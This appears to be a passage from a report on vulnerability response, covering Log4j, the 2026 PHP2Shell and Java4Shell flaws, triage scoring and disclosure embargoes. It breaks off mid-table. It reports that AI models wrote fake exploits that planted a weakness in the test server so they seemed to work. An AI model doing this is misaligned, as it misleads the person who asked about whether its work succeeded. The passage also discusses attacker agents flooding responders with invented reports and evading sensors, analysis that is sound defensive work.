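Ordinary scanning tools often missed Log4j too. Many of them check for installed programs, but Log4j was usually a file packed inside another program's files. Some developers had also copied its code into their own packages, where a list of declared components might not include it. JFrog's *Log4j Vulnerability Alert* reports that the company's researchers found hundreds of exposed packages in Maven Central while studying how well such lists reveal Log4j.

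Customers usually had to ask a product's maker whether it contained Log4j, and the maker might still be checking. Thousands of customers therefore asked the same companies the same question. On 13 December CISA opened a public list of affected products, compiled with help from software makers, independent researchers and the Dutch national cyber agency. The list let makers answer all their customers at once, but its completeness depended on the makers' own searches.

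The official list of affected components also changed during the search. Google first counted more than 35,000 affected packages because the official description of the flaw named two parts of Log4j. After a correction removed one of them, the count fell to just over 17,000, or about 4% of the library. Some teams had probably spent the first week looking for a harmless component. Google's figures on the depth of the chains come from the first, broader count, so they are only a rough guide.

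### What the search cost

One US federal department told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the Log4j flaw, equal to about 18 people working full-time for a year. The figure covers the whole response, including patching, and the Board did not say how much of it was searching. The department had to find each copy of Log4j before it could repair it. Many organisations told the Board that responding to Log4j delayed other important work, including fixing other vulnerabilities.

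Organisations also had to patch repeatedly. Publicity about the first flaw led researchers to look harder at Log4j, and they soon found more.

| Log4j version | Flaw it fixed | Date in December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | The original flaw | 10 |
| 2.16.0 | A second way for an attacker to run code | 14 |
| 2.17.0 | A way to make a program stop working | 18 |
| 2.17.1 | A way to run code by altering Log4j's settings file | 28 |

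An organisation with 300 copies of Log4j that installed every new version made 1,200 updates in under three weeks. Some of the later flaws were less urgent than others, but a tired team had to read each announcement to find out which. Teams that had recorded where they found Log4j could reuse the list. Even they may have needed a second search on 14 December, when researchers announced a flaw in the old Log4j 1.2, if they had crossed off those copies as safe from the original flaw.

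The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j, or had accurate records that let them find out quickly. They also had people with the authority to act on that information. Their security staff worked alongside the people who ran the systems, and testers examined important systems by hand. When a supplier had no patch ready, engineers removed the faulty part, blocked suspicious traffic or disconnected the machine. Israel's national cyber agency combined its scanners with information from internet providers and a detailed database of systems, and it assigned staff to critical infrastructure.

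The Board found that few organisations could respond this well. Its evidence came from volunteers, and badly run organisations had little reason to volunteer, so the true share was probably even smaller. The number of break-ins the searching prevented is also hard to estimate, because attackers used the flaw less than experts had expected.

### The copies that remain

Nearly five years after the flaw became public, the Board's forecast that vulnerable copies would last a decade or longer looks sound.

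The longest series of data comes from Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing software components. In 2022, 40% of Log4j downloads were vulnerable versions, according to SC Media's *vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. By late 2024 the share had fallen to 13%. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* reports that it was still about 13% in 2025, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. If the share had kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would have been about 7%.

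Among the ten countries with the most developers, the share was 29% in India, 28% in China and 22% in Japan, but 9% in the United States and 8% in both Brazil and France.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many vulnerable systems are running. An automatic process that rebuilds one program every night may download the same file hundreds of times a year. A company that never rebuilds its software downloads nothing, even if every copy it runs is vulnerable. SC Media described the 13% as a share of active installations, which Sonatype did not measure.

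ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites a December 2023 report by the security-testing company Veracode on more than 38,000 applications. Only 2.8% ran a version of Log4j with the original Log4Shell flaw, so most teams had evidently dealt with it. But 32% ran Log4j 1.x, which has had no support since 2015.

Sonatype blames the remaining downloads mainly on habit. Developers copy old build instructions into new projects, and often nobody is responsible for a component that came bundled inside another. An organisation that removed every vulnerable copy in January 2022 could have acquired new ones since, so it has to keep searching.

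Old copies of the software still lead to break-ins. In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* that an attacker had used the five-year-old flaw to reach servers holding 6.8 million documents. Investigators had found no sign of mass copying by then.

### Ingredient lists and inventories

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, ideally with their versions and subcomponents. An asset inventory lists an organisation's machines and programs, ideally with their locations and the people responsible for them. A hospital trying to find which of its systems were exposed to the Log4j flaw in December 2021 would have needed both.

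| Question in December 2021 | Bill of materials | Asset inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Does our billing program contain Log4j? | Yes, if the list goes deep enough | Usually not |
| Which machines run the billing program? | No | Yes |
| Who can approve switching it off? | No | Yes, if somebody keeps the names current |
| Can an attacker reach the flawed part? | No | Partly, if it records which machines face the internet |
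| Has somebody already broken in? | No | No |

The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to representatives of organisations that already used software bills of materials, and none reported having found Log4j that way. Suppliers described the same component in different ways and sometimes left out its version, so computers could not easily search the lists. Better standards could fix these faults.

A list of a program's components can't always show whether a system is exposed. In November 2026, researchers disclosed Java4Shell, a flaw in Java itself. It affects Java 17 and later, but only on certain recent Intel and AMD processors, according to CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026). Zorz's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026) also stresses that an attack depends on the processor. The same program can therefore be vulnerable on one server and safe on another, and a cloud provider may move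 it between them.

Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026), written for Java developers, traces the flaw from the packaged program to the physical machine and notes where scanners stop. Many products also include their own copy of Java, which an update to the main copy does not change. Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, reported that two days after the patch, Cisco, Elastic, Red Hat and Siemens were publishing details of which of their products were affected.

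Governments have pushed for software ingredient lists since before Log4j. A US presidential order of May 2021 set out a plan for federal suppliers to provide them. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) has a chapter on such rules in America, Europe and elsewhere. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most digital products to draw up a list from December 2027, but they need not publish it or include anything below the top level of components. A list that met only this minimum would have missed Log4j in about four-fifths of the packages that Google first counted as affected.

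Few reliable figures exist on how many organisations use the lists. PHP2Shell offers indirect evidence, because an organisation with good records could have looked up its copies of PHP within minutes.

### PHP2Shell and the missing patches

Many organisations could not tell which of their systems were exposed when two critical PHP flaws were announced in October 2026. Operators spent the day of the announcement working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A day later, Justin Timothy of the response firm GuidePoint said that many clients were patching, but just as many did not know which of their services used PHP (Alspach, *PHP Threat Is Likely Far From Over, Despite Limited Exploitation So Far*, 2026). This was one consultant's impression,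 but it closely resembles what the Board heard about Log4j.

Websites were easier to check because many of them include their PHP version in their responses to anyone who connects. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* used these version numbers to track patching worldwide, hour by hour. But some servers don't disclose their version, and an outside scan can't reach machines on a private network. Linux suppliers also often patch an old version without changing its number, so a count by version can include servers that are already patched.

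Bought equipment was harder to check. Sanabria noted that PHP runs the control pages of old home routers, storage devices, Cisco equipment and many other products designed between 2000 and 2015. The owner of a storage device would probably not list PHP among the software they run.

Many owners who found PHP on their systems had no patch to install. The flaws affected every version since 5.4, but PHP's developers had stopped supporting versions 8.1 and earlier. Cisco Talos' *Two critical RCEs in PHP core* (2026), an advisory from Cisco's security research group, gave an initial estimate that about 50% of PHP systems would not receive a patch. If that proportion holds for the 5.1 million internet addresses that ran PHP, about 2.5 million had no official fix.

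The owners of these systems can move to a supported version, but websites written for an old version of PHP may break on a new one, so somebody may have to rewrite them first. Support for PHP 8.2, the oldest version with a fix, was due to end on 31 December 2026, so an owner who upgraded only to 8.2 would need to upgrade again within about ten weeks.

Experience with other software suggests that many owners will not move to a fixed version. For example, a flaw in commons-lang, an old Java component, is fixed only in a newer line that works differently. Sonatype counted more than 155 million downloads of the vulnerable version in the few months after the fix came out in July 2025. Systems exposed to PHP2Shell could easily remain unpatched for as long as those exposed to Log4j, and a larger share of them had no direct fix at the start.

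PHP users also had to patch again in November, though Log4j users had to patch repeatedly at a much faster pace. Researchers had revealed another PHP flaw within a week of the first two, and *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that it would not get an emergency patch.

### When one search becomes hundreds

AI has already made organisations search for exposed systems more often. It helped researchers find the PHP2Shell flaws, and Cisco Talos warned of a growing wave of vulnerabilities and patches. In the same November week, organisations had to look for both Java4Shell and Ruby2Shell, a flaw in the Ruby programming language. Even a doubtful report can start a search. When someone reported a new Log4j flaw in August 2026, Sonatype's *A Reported Log4j RCE Is More Complicated Than It Looks* distinguished what was technically possible from the practical risk.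 Companies using Log4j would still have had to check whether the reported flaw put them at practical risk.

Nobody has yet had to run hundreds of urgent searches in the same week, but a hypothetical example shows how much work a good inventory could save. Suppose an organisation has 2,000 systems and needs half an hour to check each one by hand, or 1,000 hours per flaw. An inventory that lists the components of each program would take 4,000 hours to build. Each search would then take one hour, plus 50 hours to check by hand the 5% of systems missing from the inventory.

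| Number of flaws | Hours without an inventory | Hours with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,051 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 4,255 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 9,100 |

The example leaves out the effort of keeping the records current, but it suggests why organisations neglected inventories when a flaw like the one in Log4j appeared once in several years, and why that choice makes less sense now. With a hundred flaws, more than half of the remaining work comes from the few systems missing from the records.

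An inventory helps only when defenders know which component to look for. The attacker in the South Korean bank cases used a different weakness at each bank, and some of those weaknesses may have been in systems that only one bank had. If agents find a new flaw in a bank's own program, there will be no public warning about it, so the bank has to look for anything that might be wrong, which is a much larger job than looking for one component.

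AI agents could do much of this searching for the defender. An agent can read code, open packaged files, compare suppliers' notices with an inventory and ask the right person about an unidentified machine. A defender's agent also has an advantage over an attacker's, because the defender can give it passwords and source code.

The best evidence that agents can search well comes from attackers. The CyberStrikeAI agents wrote a report on each target's weaknesses, which is roughly what a defender would want. AI has also found unknown flaws in PHP's code, which is harder than recognising a known component. But neither example shows whether an agent can find every copy of a component in a large organisation. Defenders need to find every vulnerable copy because an attacker needs only one. If a company has 200 vulnerable copies and its agent finds 97% of them, six remain exposed.

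Defenders can reduce such misses by running an ordinary file scanner over the same machines and investigating every case where its results differ from the agent's. An agent may not be able to see inside a sealed product such as a medical scanner or a router, and many software makers' licences forbid customers to reverse-engineer their products. Customers still have to wait for the maker to tell them whether these products are exposed, though the maker's own agents might find the answer sooner. An agent that can read every system in a company is also a serious danger if an attacker takes it over.

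Faster searching does not guarantee faster repair. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that 87% of organisations had at least one known, exploitable vulnerability in services they were running. An agent that finds more problems for such an organisation will not help much unless someone has time to fix them.

So far, there is stronger evidence that AI increases the number of searches defenders must do than that it saves them time on those searches. Defenders already face the extra flaws, but the evidence for time savings comes from related tasks. Agents could plausibly offset most of the increase for organisations with good records and access to their own code. They will help the owners of old PHP sites much less, because these owners may not know that they run PHP and are unlikely to set an agent to look for it. Web-hosting companies can help some of them by upgrading thousands of sites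 at once, if they are willing to break a few.

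## Deciding which incidents come first

An organisation that searches carefully for exposed systems often finds more than it can fix in a week, and responders in a mass event hear from more victims than they can help. Both need triage, which means deciding which cases to handle first and which to leave for now. The organisation ranks flaws before anyone breaks in, so it has to guess what attackers will do. Responders rank victims after the break-ins, so they have to guess how much good their help will do. They can't just reuse the ranking of flaws, because an obscure flaw may let an attacker into a hospital while a famous one leads to an empty test server.

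### Which flaws to fix

Many organisations rank flaws by CVSS, a score from 0 to 10 for how much damage a flaw could do. Both PHP2Shell flaws scored 9.2. But attackers never use most high-scoring flaws, and in June 2026 CISA told US federal agencies to patch by real-world risk instead (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). Three methods help to estimate that risk.

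The simplest tool for setting priorities is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, or KEV. To be listed, a flaw needs an official identification number, reliable evidence that attackers are using it, and a remedy such as a patch, according to Risk Based Prioritization's guide for security teams, *CISA KEV*. Failed attempts count as evidence, and CISA adds a flaw within 24 hours of receiving proof, according to SC Media's *CISA details Known Exploited Vulnerabilities considerations*. A flaw is either listed or not, and each listing has a date by which federal civilian agencies must act. The June directive gives them as little as three days to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws, partly because hackers now use AI (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). The catalogue is short compared with the full list of known flaws,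 but 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026, and 75 deadlines in the previous 60 days.

Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published flaw a probability that somebody will record an attempt to use it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of response teams, runs the system. A statistical model uses records of attempts that sensors have detected against other flaws to identify which facts tend to precede attempts. These facts include the flaw's type, its age, the maker of the product and whether anyone has published exploit code. Suppose a company has 200 flaws with a probability of 1% each and five with 80% each. It should expect attempts against two of the 200 and four of the five, so it should fix the five first.

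SSVC, short for Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, is a decision tree from Carnegie Mellon University. In CISA's version, an analyst answers four questions about a flaw:

- Is anyone using it, or does exploit code at least exist?
- Could an attacker automate the attack against many targets?
- Would success give the attacker partial or total control of the software?
- How badly would the organisation's work, or the public, suffer?

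The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw at the usual time, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

The table applies all three methods to one of the PHP2Shell flaws. The SSVC columns are illustrative. They compare a hospital's appointment system with a village chess club's website, on the assumption that the flaw gives attackers total control but that exploiting it is hard to automate.

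| Date in October 2026 | KEV | EPSS | SSVC, hospital | SSVC, chess club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Not listed | No score, because the flaw was not public | No decision, for the same reason | No decision |
| 21, patch released | Not listed | First scores possible, from the public description | Attend | Track |
| 26 | Listed, with a federal deadline of 29 October | Should have risen as sensors recorded attempts | Act | Track |

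Under SSVC, the hospital would have needed to hurry five days before the catalogue listed the flaw, while the chess club could have waited for its next routine update at every stage. The club's result on 26 October would have been "Attend" instead if its analyst had judged that attackers could automate the attack, and experts disagreed about whether they could.

KEV listings and EPSS scores are the same for every organisation, so a computer can apply them to thousands of flaws in seconds. SSVC needs an analyst who knows what each machine is for, which many organisations had trouble establishing even for Log4j. It makes sense to draw up a shortlist using KEV and EPSS and save the analyst's time for the flaws on it. But neither KEV nor EPSS predicts whether a particular organisation will be breached. A 90% EPSS score means that somebody, somewhere, will very probably try to exploit the flaw,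 and a KEV entry may mean only that somebody has already tried.

### Which reports are real

Once attacks begin, many people who have not had a break-in will report one. Suppose 10,000 organisations report an incident and 1% of the reports are real. Suppose also that a quick check catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
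| Real | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not real | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged reports are real, or about one in six. The check is 95% accurate, but false reports outnumber real ones by 99 to 1, so the 5% of false reports it wrongly flags far outnumber the real ones it catches. The check is still very useful, since responders who picked reports at random would find a real one only once in a hundred tries.

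A second, equally accurate check would cut the 590 flags to about 90 real ones and 25 false ones, but it would also dismiss about five more real victims. It works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first check, and two copies of the same AI model may make the same mistakes.

### Which victims to help

Governments rank confirmed incidents on severity scales. The American scale dates from 2016 and the British one from 2018, the year after WannaCry. Their numbering runs in opposite directions, which could easily confuse people on a joint call. The rows below match only roughly.

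| United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|
| Level 5, emergency: imminent threat to large-scale critical services, the stability of government or lives | Category 1, national emergency: sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe consequences or loss of life |
| Level 4, severe: significant harm likely to public health, safety, security or the economy | Category 2, highly significant: serious impact on central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy |
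| Level 3, high: demonstrable harm likely | Category 3, significant: serious impact on a large organisation or local government |
| Level 2, medium: harm possible | Category 4, substantial: serious impact on a medium-sized organisation |
| Level 1, low: harm unlikely | Category 5, moderate: attack on a small organisation |
| Level 0, baseline: no real consequences expected | Category 6, localised: attack on an individual |

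CISA works out the American level from a score out of 100, based on eight factors that include which services have stopped, what data the victim lost, how hard recovery will be and who the attacker seems to be. At level 3 and above, federal agencies form a joint group to coordinate their work. The British category largely determines who responds. Ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre lead the response to the most serious incidents, and local police handle the least serious. The housing association whose tenants' records were stolen would probably fall into category 4 or 5 in Britain and level 1 in America.

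These scales suit a single incident better than a mass event. Attacks on sixty small doctors' surgeries could each fall into category 5 but together leave a city without family doctors, so somebody has to rate the group as well as each incident. The scales also measure an incident's severity but not how much responders could do about it. Suppose a response centre has 30 responder-hours available and three victims waiting.

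| Case | Harm that help would avert | Hours needed | Harm averted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 units | 30 | 2 |
| B | 50 units | 10 | 5 |
| C | 40 units | 10 | 4 |

If the centre takes the gravest case first, it helps A, averts 60 units of harm and has no hours left. Helping B and C instead averts 90 units and leaves ten hours to spare. In a real emergency these figures would be guesses, but B and C can still be the right choice even if the estimates are quite wrong. Helping A would have to avert more than 90 units, 50% above the estimate, to justify putting it first.

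The person in charge should deal with life-threatening incidents first and apply this rule only to the rest. Nobody can say confidently how many lost records equal a death, and a rule that needs such a figure would hide that judgement in a number. Before putting an incident first, the person in charge should check that responders can reduce the danger. A hospital with locked computers that can send its patients elsewhere may need ambulances that afternoon more than investigators.

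The rule can also go wrong when work on one case helps the others. Imagine a fourth victim, D, where ten hours of work would avert only 5 units of harm, so it ranks last. Suppose D kept excellent logs, and investigating it would reveal a shared cause and cut the work on the other three cases to a third. The centre could then deal with all four in about 27 hours and avert 155 units of harm. Early in a mass event, the best case to investigate may therefore be the one with the best evidence, even if the victim has lost very little. If AI agents break into each victim differently, investigating D would help little with the other cases, and it should go back to the end of the queue.

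Similarly, a small supplier whose server is still infecting its customers may deserve help before a large company whose data has already gone.

### What the sensors counted in October

PHP2Shell tested how well responders could rank flaws and reports much more than how well they could rank victims. Within hours of the announcement, many programs that supposedly exploited the flaws appeared online. Samantha Lewis's team at Armadin took days to sort through hundreds of them, Sabin reported. Spencer McIntyre of the security firm VulnCheck called many of the exploits "garbage and nonfunctional" (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*). They worked in a laboratory, but not against PHP as people normally set it up.

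The programmer Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, found thousands of supposed exploits on the day the vulnerability was announced, and AI seems to have produced many of them. In several, the AI model had added a serious weakness to the test server and then attacked through it, so the exploit appeared to work to the person who had asked for it. Many of the exploits shared this mistake, which Taylor attributed to people using the same few models. An analyst who saw the same method in twenty places could therefore have mistaken a repeated error for confirmation that the method worked.

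Attackers then ran these programs against the whole internet. GreyNoise runs decoy systems, and its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses by 28 October. Two had succeeded, both from the same address on the morning of 28 October. GreyNoise counted a success only when the web server on a vulnerable decoy ran the attacker's commands. Figures from other networks were very different. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) used data from equipment that protects real servers, and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) used data from decoys that record attacks but cannot be broken into. SC Media UK collected figures from the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab and Perplexity, and Constantin reported figures from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites.

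| Network | Count | Up to | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Millions of attempts | 22 October | Not a measure of success |
| OffSeq | 9 addresses | 22 October | None possible |
| CrowdSec | 1,187 addresses | 25 October | Equipment blocked the requests |
| Delft | More than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses | 26 October | None reported |
| Perplexity | No total | 26 October | 35, on a decoy set up to be easy to attack |
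| GreyNoise | 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses | 28 October | 2 |

Sensor counts are good evidence of when attacks began, which tools attackers used and whether the pace was changing. CrowdSec saw a steady rate of about 130 new addresses a day from Friday to Sunday, which did not look like an epidemic. A success on a realistic decoy also proves that an exploit works on at least one kind of system. But a count of attempts mostly measures how busy a few attackers are, because one program can send thousands of requests in an hour. Most of the 209,276 attempts used programs that could not have worked on any normal server, so the two successes do not mean that a vulnerable website had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a break-in. They are very weak evidence of how often an attacker with a good program would succeed.

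The sensors missed some confirmed break-ins. The security firm Dream recovered an attacker's tools and logs and found 24 compromised firewalls (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*), though the web address of Dream's own report refers to 25 servers. The firewalls were made by Palo Alto Networks (Jones, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*). The attacker, whom Dream believes to be Chinese, found about 19,000 firewalls through a search engine, narrowed them down to 240 by version and country, and wrote an exploit for that model. If the attacker tried all 240, about one in ten attempts worked. Two of the firewalls appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government, where the attacker went much further and took passwords and private keys.

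An attacker this selective has no reason to touch a general-purpose decoy, so these 24 break-ins may not appear in any of the counts above. Most of them happened on 23 and 24 October, when officials and most researchers still knew of no successful attack.

The widely reported break-in at a European government body should come off the list. The break-in happened, but Palo Alto Networks later told The Hacker News that it could not confirm the attacker got in through PHP2Shell. Alspach (2026) wrote in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* on 27 October that the extent of successful attacks remained unclear, and it is still hard to estimate.

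### Whether the response was excessive

The developer Luitjes (2026), in *I want my Wednesday back*, made the most careful case against security companies' advice to patch within minutes. Luitjes agreed that the flaws were critical and that everyone should patch quickly. But to use the best public exploit, an attacker had to know exactly which build of PHP a website ran and how busy its server was. Luitjes estimated that guessing both could take 50,000 attempts at about ten seconds each, or nearly six days of traffic that the owner would probably notice and block. Quiet websites with standard settings were easier targets.

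Taylor blamed the fear partly on a member of the PHP team, who had predicted that exploits would appear 15 minutes after the patch. People also assumed that AI could turn any patch into a working attack almost immediately. With Log4j, by contrast, attackers began doing damage as soon as the news broke, and they had to write their tools by hand.

Others replied that the danger was real and was just slow to arrive. Matt Suiche of the start-up Tolmo told CNBC that a team there had built a working exploit in under a day. VulnCheck built one that got around the main obstacle, and the security firm Trail of Bits reported one that worked against standard settings on busy servers. Neither the Tolmo team nor Trail of Bits is known to have released theirs. Marcus Hutchins of Expel pointed out that attackers were scanning for vulnerable servers, so several groups probably had lists of targets ready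 for when a good exploit leaked. The secrecy before the announcement, which Whittaker credited along with luck, may also have made the danger look smaller than it was.

Patching probably came too late to explain why so little happened. On 22 October, about 41 million internet-facing PHP services were still running affected versions and about 1 million were running fixed ones, according to Censys figures that Greig cited. Some of the 41 million had patches that a version number does not reveal, and companies such as Cloudflare were blocking attacks on others. Even so, a great many servers were open to attack that week, and most of them seem to have survived because the attack was difficult.

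Both sides thought people should patch, but they disagreed about how much to give up for speed. For an ordinary business, that depends on the odds of a break-in. If closing a website for a day costs a shop £5,000 and a break-in would cost it £200,000, closing makes sense when the chance of a break-in that day is above 2.5%. On 21 October, a shopkeeper who had heard the 15-minute prediction had good reason to think it was, as did the Japanese banks and airlines that took services offline. By 23 October, millions of attempts had produced no confirmed success, and 2.5% was much too high an estimate for a typical busy site. The first day's alarm was therefore reasonable given what people knew, but those who kept repeating it into the weekend had stopped looking at the evidence. Owners of old, quiet sites with no patch available had more reason to stay offline.

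### How agents could defeat the ranking

AI agents threaten triage in three ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Plausible false reports take almost no effort to produce and have been observed, but not yet as a deliberate attack on responders.** The false exploits of October came mainly from people who believed what an AI model had told them. The volunteers behind curl, a free tool for transferring data, had stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. Nobody has documented an attacker flooding an emergency line with invented victims, but it would be easy to do. If agents added 90,000 invented reports to the 10,000 in the example, the same check would wrongly flag another 4,500. Only one flag in 54 would then be real, and responders who need an hour per flag would spend 5,090 hours instead of 590.

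More staff or better software could absorb some of that. Making lying harder would be cheaper, for example by calling organisations back on a number they registered before the emergency. Small organisations are the least likely to have registered one, so the centre would need to keep a slower route open for them.

**Attackers have been observed exploiting flaws before any catalogue lists them.** Arghire reported that attempts against PHP began on 17 October, and most of the firewall break-ins came two or three days before CISA listed the flaws. In 2023, thieves were also using the MOVEit flaw six days before CISA listed it. But AI agents leave less time to react. At the European government body, an intruder whose commands looked like an AI agent's took password data within two hours. A three-day deadline that starts when CISA lists a flaw cannot prevent a theft like that. Listing flaws faster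 would protect later victims but not the first ones, because a flaw is only added after someone has exploited it.

Some weaknesses, such as default passwords and most mistakes in a bank's own software, will never be in the catalogue because they have no identification number.

So far there are only hints that attackers learn how defenders rank incidents and hide among the low-ranked ones. KEV and EPSS are public, so an agent could look up which flaws defenders are likely to leave until last and try those. The flaws' EPSS scores would rise if sensors recorded the attempts, but a careful attacker can avoid sensors. The security firm CYFIRMA told The Hacker News that suspected North Korean hackers were scanning for PHP2Shell slowly enough to avoid setting off alarms. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the intruder left a way back in and did nothing else. A responder would probably have ranked such a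 case near the bottom, but nobody knows whether the intruder intended that or simply had better targets.

The best defence is to make part of the ranking unpredictable by investigating some dismissed reports at random. In the example, the check dismissed 9,410 reports, of which only five were real. A random sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of including a real one, so the investigations would usually find nothing. But if attackers had learned to fool the check and 500 of the dismissed reports were real, a sample of the same size would almost certainly include several. The centre would then know within a day or two that its ranking had stopped working.

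## Sharing information without helping attackers

Responders can't search for a flaw, patch it or rank the incidents it causes until someone tells them how the attack works. Attackers can use the same details to build an exploit, so whoever finds a flaw has to decide how much to reveal, to whom and how soon.

Some details are much safer to share than others. Other victims can use a file fingerprint from one victim's server to search their own, and rival attackers learn almost nothing from it, although the original attacker may see it and change the file. A description of the faulty code is more dangerous because a skilled reader can use it to find the flaw. Defenders can use the fingerprint only after an attack has begun, but software makers need the description beforehand to write the patch, so the most dangerous details have to be shared first.

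### How warnings travel

| Channel | Speed | Reach | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargoed disclosure | Before the public knows | Invited companies only | High, but any member can break it |
| Sector sharing centres | Hours to days | Members, usually in one industry | High among members |
| Government alerts | Hours to days | Everyone | High, because officials check first |
| Informal chat groups | Minutes | People with an invitation | Depends on who is in the group |
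| Social media | Minutes | Everyone, including attackers | Low until somebody checks |

An embargo is an agreement to keep a vulnerability secret until a set time so that companies can prepare fixes. A sector sharing centre collects reports from its members, usually removes the victim's name, and passes on what other members can use. A bank will tell such a centre things it would never make public.

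Some channels are slower mainly because people check the information before sharing it, as NHS Digital did before its late bulletin on WannaCry. During the Log4j emergency, many of the organisations that spoke to the Cyber Safety Review Board first heard of the flaw on social media, especially Twitter. CISA used chat groups to get some of social media's speed without making the information public. Companies in its industry partnership gave it 17 threat analyses days before publishing them.

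### The Log4j leak

On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed the Apache Software Foundation a description of the Log4j flaw and a demonstration of an attack. Apache judged an embargo impractical because so many people used Log4j. Apache's volunteers wrote the fix in public, as open-source developers normally do. From 29 November, anyone could read the proposed changes, one of which named the vulnerable feature in its title. The volunteers posted a test version on 6 December without a security warning.

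Three days later, the engineer wrote again to say people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. A Chinese security company, BoundaryX, had posted a partly hidden screenshot of an exploit. The post analysed the test version, so somebody may have worked out the flaw from the fix, but the Board could not confirm this. Apache brought its official release forward to 10 December.

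One technology company later found attempts to exploit the flaw from 1 and 2 December, but thought they were tests of the engineer's demonstration. The Board searched classified and commercial records and found no other use of the flaw before 9 December, so attackers had apparently missed a fix that had been public for ten days. An attacker today could have an AI agent read every change to popular open-source projects as it appears, so developers should not expect a public fix to go unnoticed for that long again.

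Once the Log4j vulnerability was public, defenders had too much advice. The Board's sample of notices includes eight on 10 December, from Apache, government bodies in two countries and several security organisations. CISA opened a central page three days later. To save time, CISA included some advice it had not checked, which it asked readers to verify themselves.

Researchers added to the confusion by scanning the internet for vulnerable servers. In a server's logs, a researcher's harmless test can look just like an attacker's first probe. Five days after news of the flaw broke, Cloudflare saw 400 attempts a second to exploit it. Akamai, which also carries web traffic for other companies, traced about 57% of the attempts it saw in the first week to known malicious actors. The other 43% probably included unidentified attackers, so the share of harmless tests was lower.

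Researchers can make their scans easier to tell apart from attacks by publishing the addresses they scan from. GreyNoise, for example, leaves known harmless scanners out of its PHP2Shell counts. But an attacker can also claim to be a researcher, so defenders should trust only addresses that a known organisation has confirmed.

The Board also worried about who else learns of a flaw early. Chinese law requires companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. The government told the Board that Alibaba had reported this one on 13 December, after the public release. In another case, the law could give the government an exploitable flaw before a patch is available. The Board could not establish whether China had punished Alibaba for telling Apache first, as some news reports suggested. Even unconfirmed reports of punishment could discourage other engineers from reporting flaws to developers.

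### PHP2Shell before the announcement

PHP's developers chose an embargo in 2026 but had missed an earlier chance to fix one of the flaws quietly. In 2024 a German public body, the Sovereign Tech Agency, paid for a two-month audit of PHP's code. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the budget covered only the most critical parts. While fixing a problem the audit had found, a developer noticed a separate fault in how PHP handles memory.

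The security team could not agree on a repair because each option had a serious drawback. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), one would have broken existing programs, another might have let attackers crash servers, and a third would have required changes to thousands of add-ons.

AI made the danger of the PHP flaws clear. PHP joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models, and the security firm Calif audited PHP's code as part of the programme. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) recounts how Calif emailed Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, to ask for an urgent meeting and then showed the team a working attack. According to Greig, the fix was the top priority for everyone working on security at the foundation from 11 August. OpenAI and the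 security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the flaws.

The embargo lasted ten weeks, partly because the same mistake could occur in many places in PHP's code and the developers had to find them all. Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others, which turn PHP's source code into the software that people install, also had to prepare their own versions. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team did not know, and companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to block attacks on sites that had not yet patched. By the end, nearly 100 companies were taking part.

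A secret is hard to keep in a group that large. Suppose 100 companies know it, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it on any day. The chance that nobody leaks it in a week is 0.9999⁷⁰⁰, or about 93%. Over ten weeks, it falls to 0.9999⁷⁰⁰⁰, or about 50%. Most of the PHP companies probably joined late, which would have made a leak less likely.

The embargo failed in its last five days. The times below come from the PHP Foundation, the companies involved and three networks of decoys.

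| October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
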